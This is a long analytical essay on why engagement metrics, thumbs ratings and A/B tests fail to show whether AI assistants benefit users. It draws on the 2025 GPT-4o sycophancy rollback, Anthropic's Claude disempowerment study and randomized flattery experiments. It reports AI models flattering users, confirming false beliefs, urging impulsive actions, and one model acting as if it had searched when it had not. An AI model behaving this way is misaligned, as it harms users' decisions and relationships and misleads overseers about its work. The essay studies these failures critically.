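Meta assigned users at random, but the researchers calculated their margins of error as if each prompt were independent. Users were the randomization unit and prompts were the analysis unit, in the terms of *Applying the Delta method in metric analytics* (2018). Prompts from one person tend to resemble each other, since some people give many hearts and others none. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) warns that ignoring this makes the variance look too small.

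The design effect measures how much too small. It is the true variance of a result divided by the variance it would have if all observations were independent. If m is the number of prompts from the same user and ρ is the correlation between two prompts from that user,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If each user sends only one prompt, or if there is no correlation within users, the design effect is 1 and the ordinary calculation is right. When users send different numbers of prompts, m is the number of prompts per user, averaged over prompts rather than users, so heavy users raise it.

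The paper's calculation uses one million prompts for each version. At a heart rate of 0.1%, that means about 1,000 hearts for the baseline, 1,097 for the moderate version and 1,280 for the aggressive one. The difference for the moderate version is 2.12 times its standard error, just above the 1.96 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. The true standard error is larger by the square root of the design effect, so the result stops being significant once the design effect exceeds

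(2.12 / 1.96)² = 1.17

For the aggressive version, the difference is 5.87 standard errors, and the same calculation gives a limit of about 9.

The paper doesn't give enough information to calculate the design effect, but other Facebook data suggest what is plausible. *Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data* (Bakshy and Eckles, 2013) covers clicks on advertisements, where m was 18.5, on search results, where it was 35.5, and on news feed stories, where it was 20.3. Suppose m was 20 in Meta's test, and a tenth of the users gave all the hearts, each to 1% of the answers they received. Then ρ would be about 0.009 and the design effect 1.17, exactly at the limit for the moderate version. If only one user in a hundred gave hearts, each to 10% of answers, the design effect would be 2.9. The moderate result would then be well short of significance, but the aggressive one would still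 be clearly significant.

The error can be even larger. Bakshy and Eckles repeatedly split Facebook users into two groups that received the same treatment, so any significant difference between them was a false alarm. When they treated observations in two weeks of search data as independent, false alarms occurred nearly 50% of the time instead of 5%, which corresponds to a design effect of about 8. That figure is probably too high for Meta's hearts, because search clicks are much more common and probably more strongly correlated within a person. Even with a design effect of 8, the aggressive result would barely remain significant.

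The moderate version may well have increased hearts, since more weight on hearts brought a larger gain and the reward model predicted both increases. But the 9.7% figure is too uncertain to rely on. Meta could have measured that uncertainty from its own records by totaling hearts and prompts for each user and calculating the variance from those totals, or by resampling whole users instead of single prompts.

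### What hearts reveal about one person

A better calculation would still describe only the average user. Suppose someone receives 200 messages and gives hearts at the average rate of 0.1%. The chance that they leave none at all is

0.999²⁰⁰ = 0.82

With the aggressive version, the chance of a record with no hearts would be 77%. An empty record is therefore the most likely outcome under either version, even though one gets 28% more hearts.

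The real share of empty records is probably higher than 82%, because some people give hearts more often than others. If each user has 200 messages and a tenth of users give all the hearts, at 1% of their messages, then the other nine tenths always leave an empty record, and about 13% of the heart-givers do so by chance. In total, 91% of users would leave an empty record.

Collecting more messages from the same person isn't practical. For a user who gives hearts at the average rate, a provider would need about 228,000 messages from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 28% difference in that rate. At 50 messages a day, collecting them for both versions would take 25 years. A very generous user who gives hearts to 10% of answers would need about 2,000 messages from each version, which would take 80 days. The comparison would then show only which version gets more hearts from that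 user, and that version might get more because it says goodbye more often.

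## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: favourable user tests before a withdrawn release

Meta's researchers noticed the "bye" habit while they were still testing their chatbot, but OpenAI discovered a more serious fault only after release. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users who tried the new version in an A/B test had liked it, but OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with or flattered users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

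### From reward signal to rollback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment is that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not publish the weight given to each signal, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

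Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and a small A/B test also had favourable results. The safety evaluations focused mostly on malicious users and on high-stakes topics such as suicide. The only warning came from the "vibe check", in which experienced staff chat with each new model. Some of them said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed or dispelled their doubts, and it released the update based on the favourable results.

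The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving. It was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article published that November, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them anonymous. It reports that staff called the new version HH. Four employees said HH stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. A member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone,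 said the team had found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language.

The two accounts disagree about how specific the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy before the release. If the employees are right, OpenAI knew what the problem was and lacked only a measurement of it to weigh against the favourable test results.

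The rollback may also have removed only part of the problem. It restored a version from late March, which OpenAI described as more balanced. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them.

### Why the test could measure only approval

OpenAI names three kinds of evidence from its A/B tests: thumbs ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. After the release, one user mockingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT said it had potential. A sincere user with the same plan might give that answer a thumbs-up, prefer it to a sceptical one, and return the next day to work on the menu. All three measures would then favour the new version, although the user would lose money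 months later, after signing a lease.

So the test did more than overlook sycophancy. Whenever users enjoyed the flattery, it raised the score. (Experiments in the next section test how often people do prefer flattering answers.)

OpenAI also used the ratings as a reward in training and then as evidence in the test. As with Meta's hearts, a higher score would show only that the training had worked.

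It is less clear why complaints began so soon after a test that had gone well. The people who complained may have been unlike the average test user, and OpenAI has not published figures showing that most users disliked the update. Another possible reason is that users thought the praise was earned until they saw everyone else getting it. Someone in an A/B test sees only their own conversations, but after a public release people can compare answers. If that is what happened, flattery is hard to detect from one user's log, because part of the evidence is in other people's logs.

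### Return as a measure of success

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important yardstick at OpenAI by April 2025. That August, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) confirmed that the company pays attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. It also says that the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave "having done what you came for".

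Bing's engineers made a similar assumption when they chose sessions per user as a key measure. It is reasonable for a search engine, where people usually notice bad results and can easily go elsewhere, but less so for advice whose quality the user cannot judge. A user may also come back sooner after half an answer to a tax question than after a complete one. A study by OpenAI and MIT, covered later, suggests that frequent return may even be a bad sign for the heaviest users.

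Logs rarely show whether someone did what they came for, as the research on good abandonment found, though this is much closer to benefit than whether they return. Return is easy to count, which gives it an advantage when a company sets targets. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" over competition. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI later reported record numbers of daily and weekly users in a post about its business. Those totals also rise when new people join, so they are even less informative about one person than a return rate is.

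### Three failures and a hidden minority

OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A longer horizon helps when users eventually discover that an answer was bad. The café owner, for example, might change a thumbs-up to a thumbs-down after a year. But a longer horizon does not help with users who never find out, or who keep returning because they like the flattery.

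OpenAI's second explanation put more emphasis on the lack of a measure for sycophancy. This was the easiest failure to fix, because a grader can often recognise flattery in an answer without waiting to see what happens to the user. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

A company could correct both failures and still release a harmful version if it looked only at the average user. Suppose OpenAI could measure benefit perfectly and gave the old version to 10,000 users and the new one to another 10,000. The numbers below are invented.

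| Effect of the new version | 98% of users | 2% of users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit, in points | +1 | −30 | +0.38 |
| Days of use per week | +0.1 | +2 | +0.14 |

The average benefit is 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 30 = 0.38 points. If benefit otherwise varies between users with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error is about 0.15. The average is then more than two and a half standard errors above zero, so the test looks like a clear success. The average would turn negative only if the 2% lost more than 49 points each.

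Days of use are even more misleading. In this example, the people whom the new version harms are also the ones who come to depend on it, and their more frequent use makes it look better. They are 2% of the group but account for 29% of the increase in use (0.04 of 0.138 days).

The remedy is to count severe outcomes separately. If each loss of 30 points left a recognisable trace in the logs, such as a conversation about a crisis, the trace would appear for about 200 users of the new version. An analyst could compare that number with the count for the old version and would not need to know which users would have been fine without the update.

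Tests need many more users to detect rarer harms. After GPT-5's release in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or seven in 10,000, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The estimate gives an idea of the scale but doesn't show that ChatGPT caused those signs. If a new version doubled the rate from 0.035% to 0.07%, a test would need about 67,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. The reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. They sought these cases out, so the number can't be turned into a rate.

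### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI faced the opposite complaint when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o for most users, some of whom protested under the hashtag #keep4o. Within days the company brought the model back, but only for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day.

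The 0.1% figure understates how many people may have preferred GPT-4o. If it refers to all ChatGPT users, most of them could not have chosen the model, because only paying users had that option. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. Someone who used GPT-4o only on Sundays would appear in the count one day in seven, and people who had already stopped using ChatGPT would not appear at all. Even 0.1% of the 800 million weekly users that Hill and Valentino-DeVries report would be 800,000 people.

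GPT-4o may have been the best model for these users. OpenAI said that some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model. It is also possible that the users were attached to a familiar companion and that its successor would have served them as well or better. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, suggests interpreting the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational assessment of lost capability.

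Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts by protesters from nine days in August 2025. About 13% described relying on GPT-4o for work or other practical purposes, and 27% expressed attachment. One creative professional called its sudden loss "a huge blow to business", while other users mourned a friend. Nearly half of the posts that mentioned practical reliance also expressed attachment, so one person can have both reasons for protesting. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who write for an audience may exaggerate, so the percentages don't show how common each reason was among GPT-4o's users.

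A blind comparison offers some evidence that people preferred GPT-4o partly for reasons other than attachment. Surge AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers, asked 490 paid evaluators to compare GPT-4o and GPT-5 without knowing which was which. In 850 conversations on personal topics, they preferred GPT-4o 48% of the time and GPT-5 43% of the time. Surge AI calls this a clear preference, but if people were evenly divided, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in eight. Even so, evaluators with no reason to be loyal to GPT-4o chose it nearly half the time. They also marked it down for sycophancy in 9% of cases, compared with 2% for GPT-5, and some of its wins may have come from telling people what they wanted to hear.

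To tell which of the two readings is right for one user, a provider would need to give that person both models and look at more than which one they preferred.

| Evidence | If GPT-4o fits the user better | If the preference is mainly attachment |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled answers from both models, with the same memory and instructions | The user keeps choosing GPT-4o's | The preference weakens or disappears |
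| Finished work, judged by clients or colleagues | Better or quicker with GPT-4o | Much the same with either |
| Two months with the successor | The user still can't get the same help | The work recovers, though the user may still miss GPT-4o |

The first test, a blind comparison, is the easiest to run but the least conclusive, because a regular user might recognise GPT-4o from its emojis, and even one who doesn't may prefer the more flattering answer. Finished work is better evidence for the creative professional, but weak evidence for someone who used GPT-4o for companionship. For that person, the comparison would have to cover things like sleep, friendships and how they feel in hindsight about the evenings they spent with the model. If the companionship does leave them better off, their attachment is part of how well the model suits them.

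Ordinary logs could not have provided this evidence. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), a study of 61,846 #keep4o posts, reports that in September 2025 ChatGPT began switching models in the middle of sensitive or emotional conversations, whichever model the user had selected. A record of someone choosing GPT-4o therefore doesn't prove that GPT-4o wrote the answers, especially in the conversations where its warmth mattered most.

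People outside OpenAI have also largely lost the chance to run a new test. On 17 February 2026, the company removed the version of GPT-4o that matched ChatGPT's from its service for developers. According to Wu, the latest fixed copy still available dates from November 2024. After the first withdrawal, Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argued that people should get at least several months to move from one model to another, but OpenAI gave 15 days' notice of the final retirement. An overlap of several months would also have let users try both models on the same kinds of task.

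OpenAI said that feedback from GPT-4o's users had shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users could now adjust warmth and enthusiasm. Anyone who settled on GPT-5.1 soon had to switch models again, because GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on 11 March, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

### What OpenAI changed in its release tests

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing by staff, and sometimes let volunteers test a version before release.

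OpenAI was using the sycophancy tests by August. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the standard GPT-5 model scored 0.052 for sycophancy on a fixed set of conversations, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests, OpenAI also checked a random sample of answers for sycophancy, a measure missing in April, and found it 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

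However, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. If the same grader produced both the reward and the test result, GPT-5 may partly have learned to avoid the flattery that the grader recognises. The thumbs ratings had the same weakness in April, but the grader was at least meant to detect flattery, which was the fault in the April update.

OpenAI soon used the new measure in decisions about tone. When users found GPT-5 too formal, it made the model warmer, with touches such as "Good question". OpenAI said in its announcement, quoted in the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy.

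In October 2025, OpenAI added tests for users who might be especially vulnerable. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the share of answers that complied with its policies in difficult conversations. Between the August and October versions of GPT-5, this share rose from 51% to 98% on emotional reliance and from 27% to 93% on signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the low starting scores are not representative of ordinary conversations. However, the tests provide separate results for a small group of users whom an overall average would hide.

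A later method checks a model's behaviour on real requests before release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took recent ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next answer. An automatic grader then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. With a grader for flattery, the same procedure might have caught the April problem without relying on anyone's approval.

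The simulation's forecasts are useful but uneven. When a misbehaviour's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the simulation had predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4 as a whole, though, it did no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same. Its worst error was in predicting how often a model would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for the answer. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real figure was 35.2.

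By late 2026, OpenAI listed this simulation as one of several methods for measuring alignment, meaning how far its models behave as intended. *How we measure alignment* (2026) also lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. In November, an outside organisation, Transluce, announced a six-week project to review how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

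The simulation still can't show how a person changes over weeks of flattery, because it generates only one new answer per conversation. Since OpenAI removes the account identifiers first, a rate of 35 bad answers per 100,000 could mean that 35 people each got one or that one person got all 35.

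## Ratings of Claude and experiments on flattery: approval without benefit

OpenAI's A/B test showed that users liked the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, but it did not show how the model's flattery affected them. Anthropic's assistant, Claude, also has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined users' ratings of conversations in which Claude might have led someone to a false belief or to an action they would regret. Users mostly rated these conversations higher than the rest.

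### Three kinds of disempowerment potential

The researchers call people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. A transcript seldom shows this directly, because it rarely reveals the user's values. The researchers therefore mostly measured disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation is the kind that could have one of these effects.

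| Kind of potential | What could happen | Example | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The user comes to believe something false | Claude agrees that the user's partner is manipulative after hearing one side | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user adopts a moral judgement they don't really hold | The user asks Claude whether they are a good person | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
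| Action distortion | The user acts against their own values | The user sends a breakup message exactly as Claude wrote it | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The frequencies in Anthropic's summary of the study come from about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations during one week in December 2025. Personal topics carried much more risk. Roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

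An interaction can have the potential for harm without causing any. Sharma and colleagues compare this to a visit to a doctor, who controls the patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient understands about their own health. The doctor could therefore do harm, but most patients are better off for going. Likewise, someone who dreads writing to their landlord may be glad to send Claude's letter unchanged.

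A smaller model filtered out purely technical conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test with only four levels, because a model that called every mild case moderate would pass. A reader of *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, the forum post announcing the study, suspected that false alarms could outnumber real cases, which are so rare. The worry has some basis, since the model found severe reality distortion potential in only about 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations. If it wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, about 750 of those 1,140 would be false alarms.

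### Higher ratings for riskier conversations

The ratings come from a separate sample of 563,612 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025. In each one, the user had pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which shares the conversation with Anthropic. Because users choose whether to rate a conversation, the frequencies in the table don't apply to this sample.

Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up. The share was higher in conversations with moderate or severe potential, for all three kinds of potential. The researchers found the same pattern in every subject area, so programmers giving more thumbs-down when code fails can't fully explain it.

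Users may like being told what to think and do, but the ratings could have other explanations. Someone grateful for comfort may be more inclined to press a button than someone who got a sensible but unwelcome answer. A rating also covers the whole conversation, so a user might give a thumbs-up for help with a visa application even though Claude also encouraged a baseless suspicion about their brother. Finally, users rated only the answer they got, and they might have liked a more careful one just as much.

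Timing could also explain part of the difference. The thumbs-up rate rose from 73% in November 2024 to 84% in October 2025, and disempowerment potential became more common over the same period, especially after May. Flagged conversations therefore came disproportionately from months when all ratings were high. If they were three times as common from June onwards as before, and users rated them no differently from other conversations in the same month, their overall thumbs-up rate would still be about 81.2%, 1.4 points above the baseline. Comparing conversations only within the same month would remove this effect.

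Sharma and colleagues partly made up for the missing alternatives with a reward model. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each of 360 invented conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies, then selected the answer the reward model scored highest from larger and larger sets. If the reward model favoured disempowering answers, their share among the selected answers should have risen as the sets grew, but it hardly changed. The reward model, which was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, therefore did not show the strong preference for disempowering answers that the raw ratings suggest. It did not score them lower either, so training on its scores alone would probably leave disempowering answers about as common as before. The program that graded the answers for disempowerment sometimes gave different grades to nearly identical ones, which could have hidden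 a small effect.

### Ratings after regret and after false beliefs

The researchers call some conversations "actualized" because the user's own words suggested that the potential had become real. Ratings of these conversations differed depending on what had happened.

| Rated conversations | Share of thumbs-up compared with the 79.8% baseline |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential, any kind | Higher |
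| User acted on Claude's guidance and regretted it | Much lower |
| User adopted a value judgement from Claude and later disowned it | Much lower |
| User adopted a false belief or became surer of one | Higher |

The study compares different conversations and doesn't track any one person's ratings over time, so it doesn't show that people change their minds once they feel the effects of bad advice. The row on value judgements is probably also based on few cases, since the researchers found none in the 1.5 million general conversations.

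The low ratings after regret partly result from how actualized distortion was defined. An action counted only if the user took it because of Claude and then expressed regret, resentment or a sense that it did not reflect their own judgement. One group of users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". Such users would naturally press thumbs-down. Someone who sent the same message, lost a friend and blamed the friend would not be counted as a case of actualized distortion.

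Users did not have to express regret to be counted under false beliefs. A user could qualify by saying "you've opened my eyes" about something untrue. That is also praise for Claude, so the criterion itself partly explains the high ratings in this row too. The row still matters because it shows that a sincere thumbs-up can accompany a belief that harms the user. In a group of about 50 such cases, users had cancelled subscriptions, confronted people or ended relationships, and some had lost money. Most still believed what Claude had confirmed.

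A provider that asked users to rate an answer again later could still miss some of Claude's mistakes. A user who regrets sending a message could change their thumbs-up to a thumbs-down. But if Claude wrongly agreed that another user's partner was manipulative, and the user ended the relationship, they may never learn of the mistake, because they no longer see the partner whose behaviour might have revealed it. Their second rating could be as favourable as their first. Finding such mistakes requires checking whether what Claude told the user was true.

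The researchers could not follow users from one conversation to the next, so they also missed regret that users expressed in another chat or never typed. They found regretted actions in 0.018% of the general conversations and consider this a likely lower bound.

### Experiments with a model that takes the user's side

A researcher can compare how people rate agreeable and critical answers by assigning the two at random. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, after testing how often existing models side with the user.

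Researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. A model that answered at random would side with the poster about as often, so this figure alone doesn't prove flattery. The evidence from 3,027 general requests for advice is stronger, because the models endorsed what the person had done or planned to do much more often than human advisers, who did so 39% of the time.

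The two experiments involved 1,604 people in the United States. In the first, 804 participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong, as the forum's users had. In the second, 800 participants described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

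| Effect of the sycophantic model, in points (95% confidence interval) | Imagined dispute | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
| Rated quality of the answers | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
| Trust in the model's competence | +0.47 (0.14 to 0.79) | +0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
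| Trust in the model's integrity | +0.61 (0.23 to 0.98) | +0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

Participants answered on scales from 1 to 7, or 0 to 7 for trust. Willingness to repair combines the answers to three questions, about apologising, doing something to make things better and changing one's behaviour. It was 28% lower with the sycophantic model in the imagined disputes and 10% lower in the real ones. All the effects on ratings and trust favoured the sycophantic model.

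A longer version in the journal Science (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds an experiment with 801 people, bringing the total to 2,405. The researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. The journal version also analyses what participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. After a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one. These messages are closer to real behaviour than survey answers are, though writing one is not the same as apologising to someone you know.

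Because participants were randomly assigned to models, these experiments show that agreement raises approval, which Claude's ratings could not show. They are less clear about whether users benefit. The sycophantic model was compared with one that disapproved of the user's actions whatever they had done. In the live chats, the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous kinds of conflict, and nobody established who was at fault. A participant who had done nothing wrong may have been right not to apologise. Some of the gap in ratings may also reflect annoyance at unfair criticism rather than pleasure at flattery. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition and explain that people often took neutral replies as agreement. The imagined disputes avoid part of this problem, since outsiders had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but the participants had no relationship of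 their own to lose in those disputes.

The effects are also averages. Each participant used only one of the models, so nobody chose between them. The confidence interval for quality in the live chats implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If they followed a bell curve, a random rating of the sycophantic model would be higher than a random rating of the critical model about 59% of the time. One person's high rating is very weak evidence that a model flattered them, even though flattery clearly raises average ratings.

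### Who decides what is good for the user

If someone tries both models, prefers the agreeable one and keeps using it, a researcher who says it serves them badly is putting an outsider's judgement above the user's. Critics call this paternalism, which is a serious worry. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks who has the standing to define human flourishing, and suggests individuals, communities, AI companies and democratic institutions as candidates. Sharma and colleagues accept that high ratings might reflect "a robust human desire to defer". They also argue that an assistant that replaces a user's values with its own risks disempowering the user, even if this is well intended.

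People may also want different things from an assistant at different times. Someone who has just had a terrible argument may want a friend's loyalty for the evening, while knowing that it isn't a judgment about who was right. Meng (2026) raised questions about the study's method and interpretation in a letter to Science, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Cheng's team replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*. They agreed that the right human comparison depends on whether the assistant is acting as an adviser, an editor or a neutral outsider, and said that users often expect several of these roles from the same system. Their own comparison was with strangers who had no stake in the dispute.

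Judging by regret and accuracy need not be paternalistic, because users already hold these standards. A person who writes "I should have listened to my own intuition" has judged the advice for themselves. Someone who asks "am I wrong?" usually wants to know, and a comforting falsehood doesn't give them what they asked for. Users who mistake flattery for an impartial opinion have not consented to it, and participants in Cheng's experiments described the sycophantic model as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. Stanford University (2026), where most of the researchers work, suggests that neutral-sounding language helps to hide the agreement. When one user asked about having pretended to their girlfriend for two years to be unemployed, a model's answer described this as "unconventional" and attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

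This reply is convincing for regret and for facts that someone can check, such as whether two medicines are safe together. It is weaker for beliefs about another person's motives, which were the most common subject of reality distortion potential in Claude's conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 had to judge from one side of the story whether such beliefs were unfounded, so the standard of accuracy still depended on an outsider's opinion. Regret can mislead too, because good advice sometimes turns out badly. Neither standard was applied in Cheng's live chats, because nobody knew who had been right or asked participants weeks later whether they wished they had apologised. The experiments show that flattery changes people's judgement and wins their approval, but not that these participants ended up worse off by their own standards.

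Several proposals try to protect users without overruling them. *Position* (2026) argues that developers should train models for users' well-being, and proposes letting users choose how much an assistant challenges them, see its reasons and switch the challenges off. It concedes that default settings would still steer users. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) compares the assistant to a fiduciary, someone with a duty to act in a client's best interests, who advises the client but is not a moral authority over them. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving guidance on relationships, but it considers how to define and measure good guidance an open question.

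*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) recommends that an assistant point out when a user's request conflicts with preferences they have stated before. Those preferences could also give an analyst a standard, set by the user, for judging whether the model serves them. Suppose a user tells their assistant in January, "Tell me when I'm being unfair to my sister." In March they describe a quarrel in which they were plainly unfair, the assistant takes their side, and they press thumbs-up. The answer failed them by the standard they set in January, and the analyst can say so without deciding how they ought to live.

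## Trials that follow the same users for days or weeks

Cheng's participants gave their opinions right after talking to a flattering or critical model, and nobody asked them again a month later. Other researchers have followed the same people for longer. Suppose someone talks to an assistant for an hour every night in March and mentions feeling lonely. The log doesn't show how lonely they were before they started, how often they see friends, or whether the conversations helped more in the first week than in the fourth. A researcher can find out by surveying them before, during and after that month.

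Some effects appear only outside the chat. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) found that three weeks of using sycophantic AI left people less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. Repeated surveys alone can't show what caused such a change, so the causes a trial can identify depend on what the researchers assigned at random.

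### Emotional use that averages hide

An early example is *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, by Phang, Lampe and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab (March 2025). It combined an analysis of more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, a survey with 4,076 responses and a month-long trial.

To protect privacy, the researchers used only automatic classifiers to search the conversations for signs of emotional engagement, such as seeking support or expressing affection. They concentrated on heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode, in which people speak with ChatGPT. A heavy user was anyone who ranked among the 1,000 most active voice users on at least one day. Of the roughly 6,000 heavy users who mostly spoke English, the majority rarely or never showed a given sign. The top tenth showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their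 conversations.

OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* warns that platform averages may not reveal effects on a small group of users. For example, if 1% of users showed emotional signs in half of their conversations and everyone else did in 1% of theirs, the platform average would be 1.49%. If a new model raised the small group's share from 50% to 80%, the average would rise to only 1.79%, an increase a provider could easily overlook.

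Phang and colleagues also fitted a trend to each heavy user's record. Most trends were flat or falling, but a small group showed more emotional signs over time. The researchers could not tell from the logs whether the model had caused this or something had happened in the person's life. Survey answers helped check the classifiers, since users who called ChatGPT a friend showed more emotional signs. But only about 400 people both chose to answer the survey and had enough conversations in English.

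### What the month-long trial randomized

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial in detail. Participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. Participants chose how long to continue beyond five minutes.

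| Comparison | Assigned at random? | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Voice or text | Yes | For the same time spent, voice users were less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot |
| Personal or open topics | Yes | For the same time spent, people with personal topics were lonelier but less dependent |
| More or less time per day | No | People who spent more time were lonelier, socialized less and were more dependent |
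| Start or end of the month | No | People were slightly less lonely at the end but also socialized less |

Heavier use was therefore associated with worse outcomes, but the trial doesn't show that it caused them. The researchers adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but not for later events, such as a breakup in the second week that left someone lonelier and led them to chat more. The association was also modest. Time spent had a correlation of −0.22 with the change in socializing, so it accounted for about 5% of the variation.

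A provider can't tell from hours of use alone whether the chatbot is making people lonely, helping people who were already lonely, or failing to help them.

The adjustment for time also makes the randomized results harder to interpret. People assigned the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for those assigned text. If the voice did harm by keeping people talking longer, comparing users as if they had spent equal time would leave out that harm.

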